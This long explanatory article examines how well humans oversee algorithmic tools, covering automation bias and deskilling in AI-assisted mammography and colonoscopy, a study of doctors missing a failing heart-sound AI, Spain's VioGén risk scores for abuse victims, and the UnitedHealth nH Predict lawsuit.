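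When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. The 11 least experienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Even the most experienced followed many wrong suggestions that they would probably have rejected if reading alone.

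In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published a newer experiment that used a real commercial AI. AuntMinnie describes it in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers read the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

When the AI gave a false alarm by marking a healthy area as suspicious, however, readers were more likely to give the correct all-clear than when they read alone (39% against 21%). Readers can re-examine a marked area and dismiss the mark, but when the AI misses a cancer, they have no mark to check. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked only slightly less closely at the cancers that the AI had missed, with an average fixation of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Inattention may therefore explain only part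 of the drop, and some readers may have seen the tumour but convinced themselves that it was not suspicious.

### How a programme can improve although its readers follow wrong suggestions

The laboratory studies measured how doctors perform when the AI is wrong, and MASAI measured how they perform overall. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then

*overall accuracy* = (1 − *e*) × *accuracy when the AI is right* + *e* × *accuracy when the AI is wrong*.

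In the 2023 experiment, the AI was wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten (*e* = 30%). The most experienced radiologists were correct in 82% of cases when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong, which gives an overall accuracy of about 71%. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases, their overall accuracy would be about 80%, because it would mislead them far less often, even though they would be just as easy to mislead. This is only an illustration, since people may well check a system less carefully when it is seldom wrong.

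Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in laboratory studies. In the Nottingham study, 40 of the 60 cases showed cancer and the AI missed 14 of them, because the researchers needed enough errors to study. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in about six women in 1,000.

Some of the Swedish radiologists probably overlooked a tumour because the AI had given it a low score. Such a tumour would then have been counted as an interval cancer, so MASAI's results already include this harm, and the benefits outweighed it. The trial does not establish that the radiologists resisted automation bias, and it reports no detection rate or false override rate that would show whether they did. Reducing the remaining harm still requires the laboratory work, which shows where it is likely to occur.

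### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

A Polish study of colonoscopy tested what happens to doctors' own ability after they have used AI for a while, which MASAI did not do. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

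Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of another trial, using it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

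The drop may be the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, but something else that changed that winter could have caused it, because examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced.

Much changed besides the use of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

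Two other results are reasons for caution. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived. Deskilling could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss, but so could a change in the patients, which would lower the rate with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit if the unaided performance of doctors in the control group has already declined. If we compare only days in the later months, for example, AI seems to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

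### Replies and a Norwegian follow-up

In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who get reliable help with one part of a task practise that part less and turn their attention to others. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that only rigorous trials could show whether the effect was real.

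Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested it differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

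| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both results are right, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively on their AI-free days because they were used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. That would be a problem of attention that could disappear within weeks of removing the AI. An earlier experiment, which both papers cite, found that endoscopists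 moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Trainees also improve with time, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine in only one study, the Polish one. For now, deskilling among doctors is a plausible risk worth testing in a randomised trial.

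### Heart sounds and an AI that slowly failed

The AI in these studies worked as intended. A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if the AI malfunctioned, perhaps because of a software fault or a new type of recording device. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

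Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation for each one from what they believed was an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had actually set its answers by hand. Its recommendations were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

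The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they would have done better by copying the AI, as often happens when people work with a machine that outperforms them. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so they corrected 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have corrected by tossing a coin.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had got worse. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. More experienced participants did no better, although the study included only 11 fully experienced physicians.

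### Why forming a view first did not help

A common remedy for automation bias is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think the case through. Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and then let them revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

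Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group and only ten sounds, this is too little evidence to say the method does harm, but it clearly failed to protect them.

The participants' own hearing was not the cause, since their first answers, before they saw the recommendation, stayed about as accurate from the first block to the last. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with a system they believed to be 96% accurate.

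Given what they had been told, that was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time by herself, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree about 22 times, and the AI will be right in 19 of those, so she should usually defer to it. But if the AI fails completely, they will disagree about 80 times, and she will be right every time. Each disagreement looks the same to her as before, so the only sign of the failure is how many there are, and people who are concentrating on one patient after another do not keep count.

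A hospital that records doctors' first answers could easily have a computer compare them with the AI's and raise an alarm when disagreements become more frequent. Cognitive forcing would then be useful even if it changed no diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and providers are better placed than busy doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients.

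Another option is to let someone else settle the disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists didn't see the AI's result while reading, so they weren't under pressure to revise their opinions to match an AI with an impressive record. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a conference of doctors, even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious.

The experiment has clear limits because real doctors also see the patient, real systems rarely fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Still, fatigue and time pressure would probably make a malfunction even harder to notice in a hospital than in a quiet room.

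### What this means for patients

A woman invited to a screening programme that works like MASAI has good reason to accept AI-supported reading. Radiologists are more likely to find a cancer if she has one, and her chance of a false alarm is the same as without AI. But screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five, so a woman who notices a lump should see a doctor even after a clear result.

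A patient should be less reassured by a clinic that can say only that a doctor checks the AI, because the doctors in all three experiments did that too. It is more useful to ask whether the clinic follows up the cases it has cleared, and who would notice if the software began to fail.

The benefit of AI in colonoscopy is less certain. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, AI leads doctors to remove 11 to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless, and each removal carries a small risk. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths.

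### Training new doctors

Inexperienced doctors have the most to gain from AI but are also the easiest to mislead. The Norwegian trainees improved while they had AI and the experienced doctors did not, much as beginners gained most in the call centres. In the 2023 mammography experiment, the least experienced readers followed wrong suggestions most often. A trainee may therefore perform well for months with a good system but be unable to tell when it fails.

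The call-centre agents stayed faster when their tool failed, but the Norwegian trainees showed no clear lasting benefit. Their trial may have been too small to detect a modest one. Hospitals should not assume that doctors who do well with AI are also learning to work well on their own.

In a letter, two other endoscopists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, formal competence tests, and teaching on the types of growth that AI finds less reliably. In a letter published beside theirs, van de Sande and colleagues call for hospitals to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a loss of skill before it harms a patient. Having trainees make their own judgement before seeing the AI's may also be worth keeping because it makes them practise, even though it takes longer and did not help anyone catch a failing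 AI.

Most of today's senior radiologists and endoscopists trained before AI was in use. MASAI's good results may depend partly on that training, and Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants. Sorting examinations as MASAI did also removes almost half of the readings, some of which might have given junior doctors practice. No study has yet followed doctors who trained with AI from the start, so hospitals that adopt it will have to plan practice for junior doctors.

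### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? The radiologist can call a woman back whatever the AI's score. When only one radiologist reads an examination, though, no colleague will correct her if she wrongly clears it.
2. With what information? She has the image itself, which is far better than a bare score. She usually knows the AI's accuracy only from past tests, and that figure may no longer be true.
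3. In how much time? Readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 25 seconds per case when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Extra marks therefore use up some of the time that AI is meant to save.
4. Under what incentives? Hospitals that are short of radiologists want fewer readings. That is a good reason to adopt AI, but it also makes it tempting to spend none of the saved time on follow-up or on practice without AI.
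5. With what remedy for the affected person? A woman with a false alarm learns the truth from further tests. A woman whose cancer was missed may learn of it only when she has symptoms, and may never know what the AI showed. Patients may not even know that AI was involved, since the Polish trial had official permission to use it without asking for their consent.

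## Spanish police and the risk scores for women who report abuse

When a woman in Spain tells the police that her partner or former partner has abused her, an officer fills in a form, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much police protection she gets. Police have used this system, VioGén, since July 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own. By January 2025, the police had used VioGén to make more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women.

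The police officer both uses the risk score and oversees it. The score affects the woman who reports abuse and also the man she reports, since some police measures apply to him. The officer has to judge the risk of future violence, which good protection may prevent, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI can look at the scan again.

### From the interview to the risk level

The current rules come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), a protocol that took effect at the end of June 2025. The officer, never the woman herself, completes a questionnaire, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". Officers should compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the man himself.

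The form had 35 questions in early 2025, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The questions covered the severity of the abuse, the man's access to weapons, his mental health, and whether the woman had left him or was thinking of leaving. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of technology, lists other indicators, including death threats, extreme jealousy and the woman's own belief that he might kill her.

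The original formula was simple enough to work out by hand. Each indicator present added a fixed number of points, and the total fell into one of five bands. The developers of version 4.0 set the points by following 3,907 women who had reported abuse in autumn 2015 and recording which ones reported it again by the following April. The table shows that version's bands, the reassessment intervals in the 2025 protocol, and the number of active cases on 31 October 2025 from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

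| Level | Points in version 4.0 | Next routine reassessment, from 2025 | Active cases, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (abolished in 2025) | 0 to 9.4 | | |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | within 60 days, or 90 if no court measure is in force | 89,006 |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | within 30 days | 14,753 |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | within 7 days | 988 |
| Extreme | over 45.3 | within 72 hours | 23 |

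The developers wanted few women in danger to fall into the bottom band and most serious cases to reach at least medium. They also matched the number of women in each band to the resources that police had. A "low" score therefore partly reflects how many women the police had the resources to protect. Eticas concludes that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. This slightly overstates the effect, because the bands are fixed in advance and do not change with each year's budget.

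Once the level appears, officers can raise it if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they cannot lower it. They must finish the assessment before the woman leaves the station, but can redo it for up to 72 hours, until the file goes to court. The judge and prosecutor receive the level and all the answers. Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk of homicide. If that risk is high, the report recommends that the court order an expert evaluation.

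Each risk level comes with compulsory protection. A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock, and one at high risk may get an escort, the BBC reports. Officers also agree a personal safety plan with the woman. They must tell her what her level is and which indicators matter most in her case, and keep proof that they did.

Officers use a second form to reassess the risk over time. For women at medium risk or above, they do the first reassessment within 15 days. If there is a new complaint or a breach of a court order, the officer fills in the first form again. Police can stop monitoring a low-risk case if no court measure is in force and the officer sees no conditions that could lead to another assault, but only after contacting the woman at least once.

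### What VioGén 2 changed

The new platform, VioGén 2, started in October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025), and the protocol followed in summer 2025. The system still does not use machine learning, and its cut-off points do not adjust automatically as cases come in.

The most visible change was the end of the "negligible" level. The ministry conceded that the label was inaccurate, because some women who received it later suffered serious assaults. Most women given that label would now be called low-risk. The share of active cases rated below medium has hardly changed, from 87% in 2021, when it included negligible and low, to 85% in October 2025, when all were low. The new label is still more accurate, and it may encourage women to stay cautious. But low-risk cases without a court measure can now wait 90 days for reassessment, whereas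 Eticas reported in 2022 that police reassessed all low-risk cases every 60 days.

The ministry also added a period of supervision before officers close certain complicated cases. In October 2025, 6,291 cases were in this phase.

The reform gave officers little new discretion over the score. Under the protocol, the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but can only raise the score, which was already the rule when Eticas wrote. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), a legal analysis of VioGén, nevertheless interprets the reform as an attempt to widen human oversight.

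An older case shows why the ministry might want such a rule. As del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts, the formula rated a woman who had reported her husband as low-risk, and Civil Guard officers lowered the rating to negligible without further enquiries. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court ruled against the ministry for protecting her poorly. The one-way rule prevents this mistake, but it also stops officers from correcting a score that is too high. Officers may then be assigned to escort a woman who doesn't need it, leaving fewer to protect others.

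### What 95% agreement can show

Critics of VioGén often cite a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas takes this as evidence that officers have delegated the decision to the system. Sanz Gallardo attributes the 95% figure to Eticas's audit, which makes it look newer than it is. The figure predates version 4.0 of the form, the homicide calculation and VioGén 2.

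Even for 2014, the figure is consistent with very different kinds of oversight. For example, three police stations might each assess 1,000 women, with officers at each station raising 50 scores and keeping the other 950.

| Invented station | Scores that are too low | Of these, how many officers raise | Agreement | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| B | 50 | 3 | 95% | 6% |
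| C | 200 | 50 | 95% | 25% |

Officers in station A find every error. Those in station B do no better than if they picked files at random. Those in station C raise a score only with good reason, but the formula is so poor that 150 women are still assigned too low a risk level. Only the detection rate distinguishes these stations, and the 2014 figure does not include it.

It would be hard to measure how often officers correct wrong scores, because what later happens to a woman does not show whether her score was right. A woman at low risk may still be attacked, and police protection may keep a woman in great danger safe. Specialists could reassess a random sample of files without seeing the score or the officer's decision. The ministry could then count how often officers had raised the scores that the specialists thought too low.

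The 95% also covers only the last step, when officers accept or raise the score. Officers use their judgment earlier, when they decide whether a shove counts as serious violence or whether a man's messages amount to harassment. An officer who is worried about a woman might answer "yes" to such questions more readily and then have no need to raise the score. Another might mark many answers as "not known" and accept the resulting score. Both would appear in the statistics as having agreed with the system.

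Still, officers may defer too much to the automatic score. Eticas cites research suggesting that they relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload. If so, some of their agreement with the score came from lack of time, since the formula did not become more accurate when they got busier. This would be the same kind of automation bias that doctors showed in the laboratory, but there is much less evidence of it from police stations.

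### Deaths among women with low scores

The New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. In 55 of these cases, the woman's level had been negligible or low. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which seems to combine the review's result with a larger count of women killed after an assessment.)

VioGén can rate most of the women who are later killed as low-risk without being wrong more than half the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that police assess 100,000 women and rate 85,000 as low-risk and 15,000 as medium or above. Over the next year, men kill 17 women from the first group and 15 from the second.

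- Of the 32 women who died, 17 had a low score, or 53%.
- Of the women with a low score, 1 in 5,000 died.
- Of the women with a higher score, 1 in 1,000 died.

The women with higher scores were in five times as much danger, so the score was useful to the police. More than half of the 32 deaths were still in the low-score group, because it was much larger. If the score had been unrelated to danger, about 27 of the deaths would have been in that group.

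The same reasoning gives a rough check on the real figures. Between 2015 and 2021, 87 to 94% of active cases were rated negligible or low risk. If the scores had no connection with danger, about nine in ten of the 98 women would have had one of those ratings, but the review found that 56% did. The comparison is inexact because risk levels change during a case and the review may cover other years. It also makes VioGén look worse than it is in one respect, because women at extreme risk who are saved by police protection do not appear among the deaths, which raises the share of deaths with low scores.

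None of this makes 55 deaths acceptable. The review shows that most of the women who died had not reached the risk levels at which police pay close attention. It is hard to identify these women without also flagging many others. According to developers' figures reported by Eticas, the separate homicide calculation picks out 84% of cases that end in a killing but also 40% of those that do not. Used alone on the hypothetical 100,000 women, it would flag about 27 of the 32 who die, along with some 40,000 others. In practice police flag fewer women, because the warning requires at least a medium risk level, so they probably miss more deaths.

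The number of killings is small next to the number of cases. Men killed 48 partners or former partners in Spain in 2025, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025), and 26 more in the first half of 2026, according to its *Principales datos Junio 2026* (2026). Many of the women killed never had a risk score. From 2009 to 2019, only 27% of the women killed in the regions that use VioGén had previously gone to the police, so even a perfect formula could not have helped the rest.

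### What women knew about their scores

Eticas first asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas audited the system from outside, using public records and interviews. It interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and found them through the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors of domestic violence.

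Of the women, 35% said nobody had told them their risk level. One thought the score was used to calculate the distance in a restraining order. Another had heard officers say "VioGén" without knowing what it meant. Over 80% described problems with the questionnaire, which they often had to answer just after an assault. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another was turned away at one station and told to go back to her own country. When she tried in a different city, officers took her report and VioGén rated her as high-risk.

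The 31 women all came from a single network, so these percentages are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of others in the system, as Eticas acknowledges. Women who join a survivors' organisation may have had worse experiences than most, or may know more about their rights. The interviews are better evidence of how an assessment can go wrong. For the woman who had to travel to another city, the first officer never entered her case. If she had given up after that visit, she would not have been counted in any agreement rate.

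The audit's statistics are weaker. Eticas examined 126 women who were killed after reporting abuse and counted the 71 without a protection order as women VioGén had missed. But Eticas did not have the women's scores, and judges grant these orders. Eticas also claims that women without children received lower scores, but it based this on only 21 women and again on court orders.

### Lina's case and the ministry's defence

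In January 2025 a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena, near Málaga, because her former partner had been threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium. A court refused her request for a restraining order. Her cousin told the BBC that Lina had wanted to change the locks. On 9 February she died in a fire at her home after her former partner allegedly let himself in with his key. Police arrested him.

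Lina was rated at medium risk, which called for a follow-up within 30 days, and she died after about three weeks. A high score would have required a follow-up within a week. The 15-day limit in the present protocol would also have fallen before her death, although nobody can know whether a visit would have saved her. A count of low scores, like the one in the judicial review, would not include her among the women VioGén rated too low, because it leaves out women who had a medium score and got too little help.

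Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, accepted that something had gone wrong with Lina's assessment, though her unit had not handled it. She defended VioGén as a precise way to follow each case and said that only the killer was guilty. She is right about that, but the police still need to know why the assessment failed.

Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped develop the forms and leads research on gender violence at the ministry, dismissed the Eticas audit because it did not use VioGén's data. That is a fair criticism of the audit's statistics, but the ministry itself withheld the data. He also said that police protection substantially reduces the likelihood of further violence. Even if it does, protection could be going to the wrong women, which an audit of the scores would test.

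### Access to the data and the effect on courts

López-Ossorio told the BBC that an external audit might endanger women whose cases are on file. This is a serious concern, since an abuser who learned a woman's address could kill her. But researchers do not need names or addresses to compare scores with later assaults, and they could work on the ministry's own computers.

When the BBC published its report in 2025, the ministry had seldom given academics access, and VioGén had not been independently audited. Sanz Gallardo repeats in 2026 that there has been no independent audit, but she relies on Eticas's 2022 report. She also calls the formula opaque, which is only partly true of the older version, because López-Ossorio published its bands and method in 2017.

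She worries mainly about judges. She argues that a label such as "low risk" creates a first impression that colours everything a judge reads afterwards, and that judges cannot examine how the system arrived at it. This is plausible, but she offers no data from courts. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), an official guide for officers, describes the assessment as an aid to decisions that does not prove the reported facts. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that the assessment is one of several things she considers. She sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low scores and refuses them to women with medium or high ones.

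One judge's account is not enough to show how VioGén influences courts or police, and the criminologist Juan José Medina of the University of Seville says nobody has studied this systematically. He does know that some courts grant restraining orders much more readily than others.

The fixed risk bands would let researchers with access to the data do a good study by comparing women just below and just above a cutoff. In version 4.0, a total of 21.8 points meant low risk and 21.9 meant medium, although women with these totals were in practically the same danger. If judges granted clearly more orders just above the cutoff, the label itself would be influencing them. The same comparison would show whether the extra protection at medium risk prevents assaults, without denying anyone help for the sake of an experiment.

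### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? The officer can raise the level but not lower it. A judge can grant a restraining order whatever the level.
2. With what information? The officer can question the woman and check her account. But Eticas reports that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who worked with VioGén specialised in gender violence.
3. In how much time? Officers need a level before the woman leaves the station, when she may be in shock. The 72 hours for revision help only if someone uses them to fill in the missing answers.
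4. Under what incentives? A higher level commits the police to more work. If a unit cannot provide the protection, its officers have to refer the case to someone who can assign more staff. An officer may also feel safer keeping a score that turns out wrong than explaining a personal decision.
5. With what remedy for the affected person? A woman can return with new information, which obliges the police to reassess her, or ask a court for protection. She is better placed to do either if officers have told her the level and the reasons for it, as they now must.

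## Insurance staff, predicted lengths of stay and patients: the UnitedHealth case

An older patient who leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip often needs weeks of nursing and physiotherapy before she can live at home. In the United States, her insurer can stop paying for this care while she is still receiving it. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, owns an algorithm called nH Predict that estimates how long such a patient will stay in care. Since November 2023, the company has been defending a lawsuit in which patients and their families claim that it used the algorithm instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth replies that the tool helps staff to plan and that a doctor makes every decision to deny payment.

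The case also concerns how free staff were to disagree with the prediction. Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén score. But according to employees who spoke to journalists, UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set staff a target of keeping patients' stays almost exactly as long as the algorithm predicted.

### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Its members can choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits under contract with the government. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that more than 31 million people had chosen it by 2023. Their investigation appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

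Care after a hospital stay is called post-acute care. Insurers have a legitimate reason to check it, because for years nursing homes made high profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed for care that nobody needed. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital. The patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only such a facility can provide.

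nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. It then produces a six-page report with her expected recovery, length of stay and discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth to manage such care, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes from that month recorded that she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help.

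A prediction based on similar patients can be right on average and still be wrong for many of them. Suppose ten patients like Walter needed 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 30 days. Their average is 16.6 days, but four of them needed longer, one by almost two weeks. Medicare's test is whether this particular patient still needs daily skilled care, which cannot be determined from an average.

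### Who may approve and who may deny

In a February 2026 brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, UnitedHealth said it has about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physiotherapists who work directly with patients and facilities. About 460 of them handle prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before care begins, and 1,500 review patients already in a facility.

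A coordinator may approve care but may not deny it. If she cannot establish that a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians. The director reads the patient's clinical information and decides. If he ends coverage, the patient receives a notice through the nursing home and has to leave, pay for her own care or appeal.

The coordinator uses nH Predict. No denial takes effect without the medical director, but the company says he does not rely on the algorithm's output. By that account, he is making a medical decision rather than overseeing the AI, even though he looks like the human in the loop. Someone else would then have to notice if the predicted stays were too short.

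### The company's defence

According to UnitedHealth, whose account is supported by signed declarations, coordinators use the prediction to prepare for a patient's return home, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. These things take time, so a rough discharge date is useful even if it turns out to be wrong. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

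The company says in its brief that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and have never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of prior authorisation work in May 2023. The company has agreed to hand over documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied.

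The brief acknowledges that coordinators use the prediction to help decide when to next review whether a patient still qualifies, although they remain responsible for the schedule. This could explain why payment often stops around the predicted date. If someone asks on day 16 whether a patient still needs care, any denial will come soon afterwards, even if the doctor never sees the prediction. A denial on day 17 is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm made the decision.

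Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's account. Two days before her denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate as a reason she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This was in 2019 and another company insured Walter, so her case does not show how naviHealth treated UnitedHealth's members.

### The reported 1% target

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises what Ross and Herman reported next. NaviHealth told its case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who did not follow the predictions risked dismissal, according to STAT's own summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied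 by AI*.

The patients' lawyers repeat these claims in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), citing STAT as the source for the target. The complaint and the articles are therefore a single piece of evidence about the target. UnitedHealth denied the target and the threat of discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (4 September 2026). Such an answer responds to the complaint paragraph by paragraph and gives few reasons, so it does not show what targets, if any, coordinators had.

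For one patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. A target that tight makes sense only as a total over many patients, and STAT's summary calls it an "overall target".

### How a target can remove discretion

If a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16 days, their predicted stays total 320 days. A 3% target lets the total run over by 9.6 days, and a 1% target by 3.2 days. If one patient gets an infection and needs another week, the coordinator can approve it and still meet the 3% target. With a 1% target, she can approve it only if her other patients leave almost four days early in total, or if she accepts a bad result in her next appraisal.

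In both cases, her job description lets her approve any stay she considers necessary without a countersignature. But each approval beyond the predicted length now counts against her, and a second patient with a complication would count against her further. She can avoid this by referring the patient to a medical director, which her job description also allows. Australia's Robodebt staff faced a similar conflict between their powers and their targets.

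UnitedHealth argues that coordinators' targets are irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny anything. But a patient whose coordinator approves her stay never comes before a medical director. The share of patients who lose coverage is

*share denied* = *share referred* × *share of referrals that doctors deny*.

If coordinators refer 10% of patients and doctors deny half of those, 5% of patients lose coverage. If a target leads coordinators to refer 20% and doctors still deny half, 10% lose coverage, even though no doctor has looked at a prediction. Doctors who judge each case well should deny a smaller share when the added cases have weaker grounds for denial, and the process depends on them doing so. Ross and Herman's sources said the doctors deferred to the algorithm, while the company says they decided independently.

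A tight target would also make the algorithm hard to check. The obvious test of nH Predict is to compare predicted stays with actual ones. If staff have to keep the two within 1% of each other, the predictions will look almost perfect even if they don't match what patients need. As of March 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well the algorithm performs in practice.

### The alleged 90% error rate

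The patients' most widely repeated claim is that nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". They base this on appeals, alleging in their complaint that over 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them with the insurer or before a federal administrative judge. In its answer, UnitedHealth disputes the figure and says it appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market instead of the company's own plans.

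Even if the figure were right for UnitedHealth, it would not be the algorithm's error rate. nH Predict predicts a number of days, and its error is the difference between that number and the days the patient needed. A reversed denial shows that a later reviewer rejected the decision, and the fault may lie with the prediction, the coordinator, the doctor or an incomplete file.

It would not be the error rate of all denials either, because most patients do not appeal. If a share *a* of patients appeal and a share *r* of those win, then *a* × *r* of all denials were found wrong on appeal. The unappealed denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The table assumes that patients win 90% of appeals and that appeals always reach the right answer.

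| Patients who appeal | Denials that appeals show to be wrong | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% to 99% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% to 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

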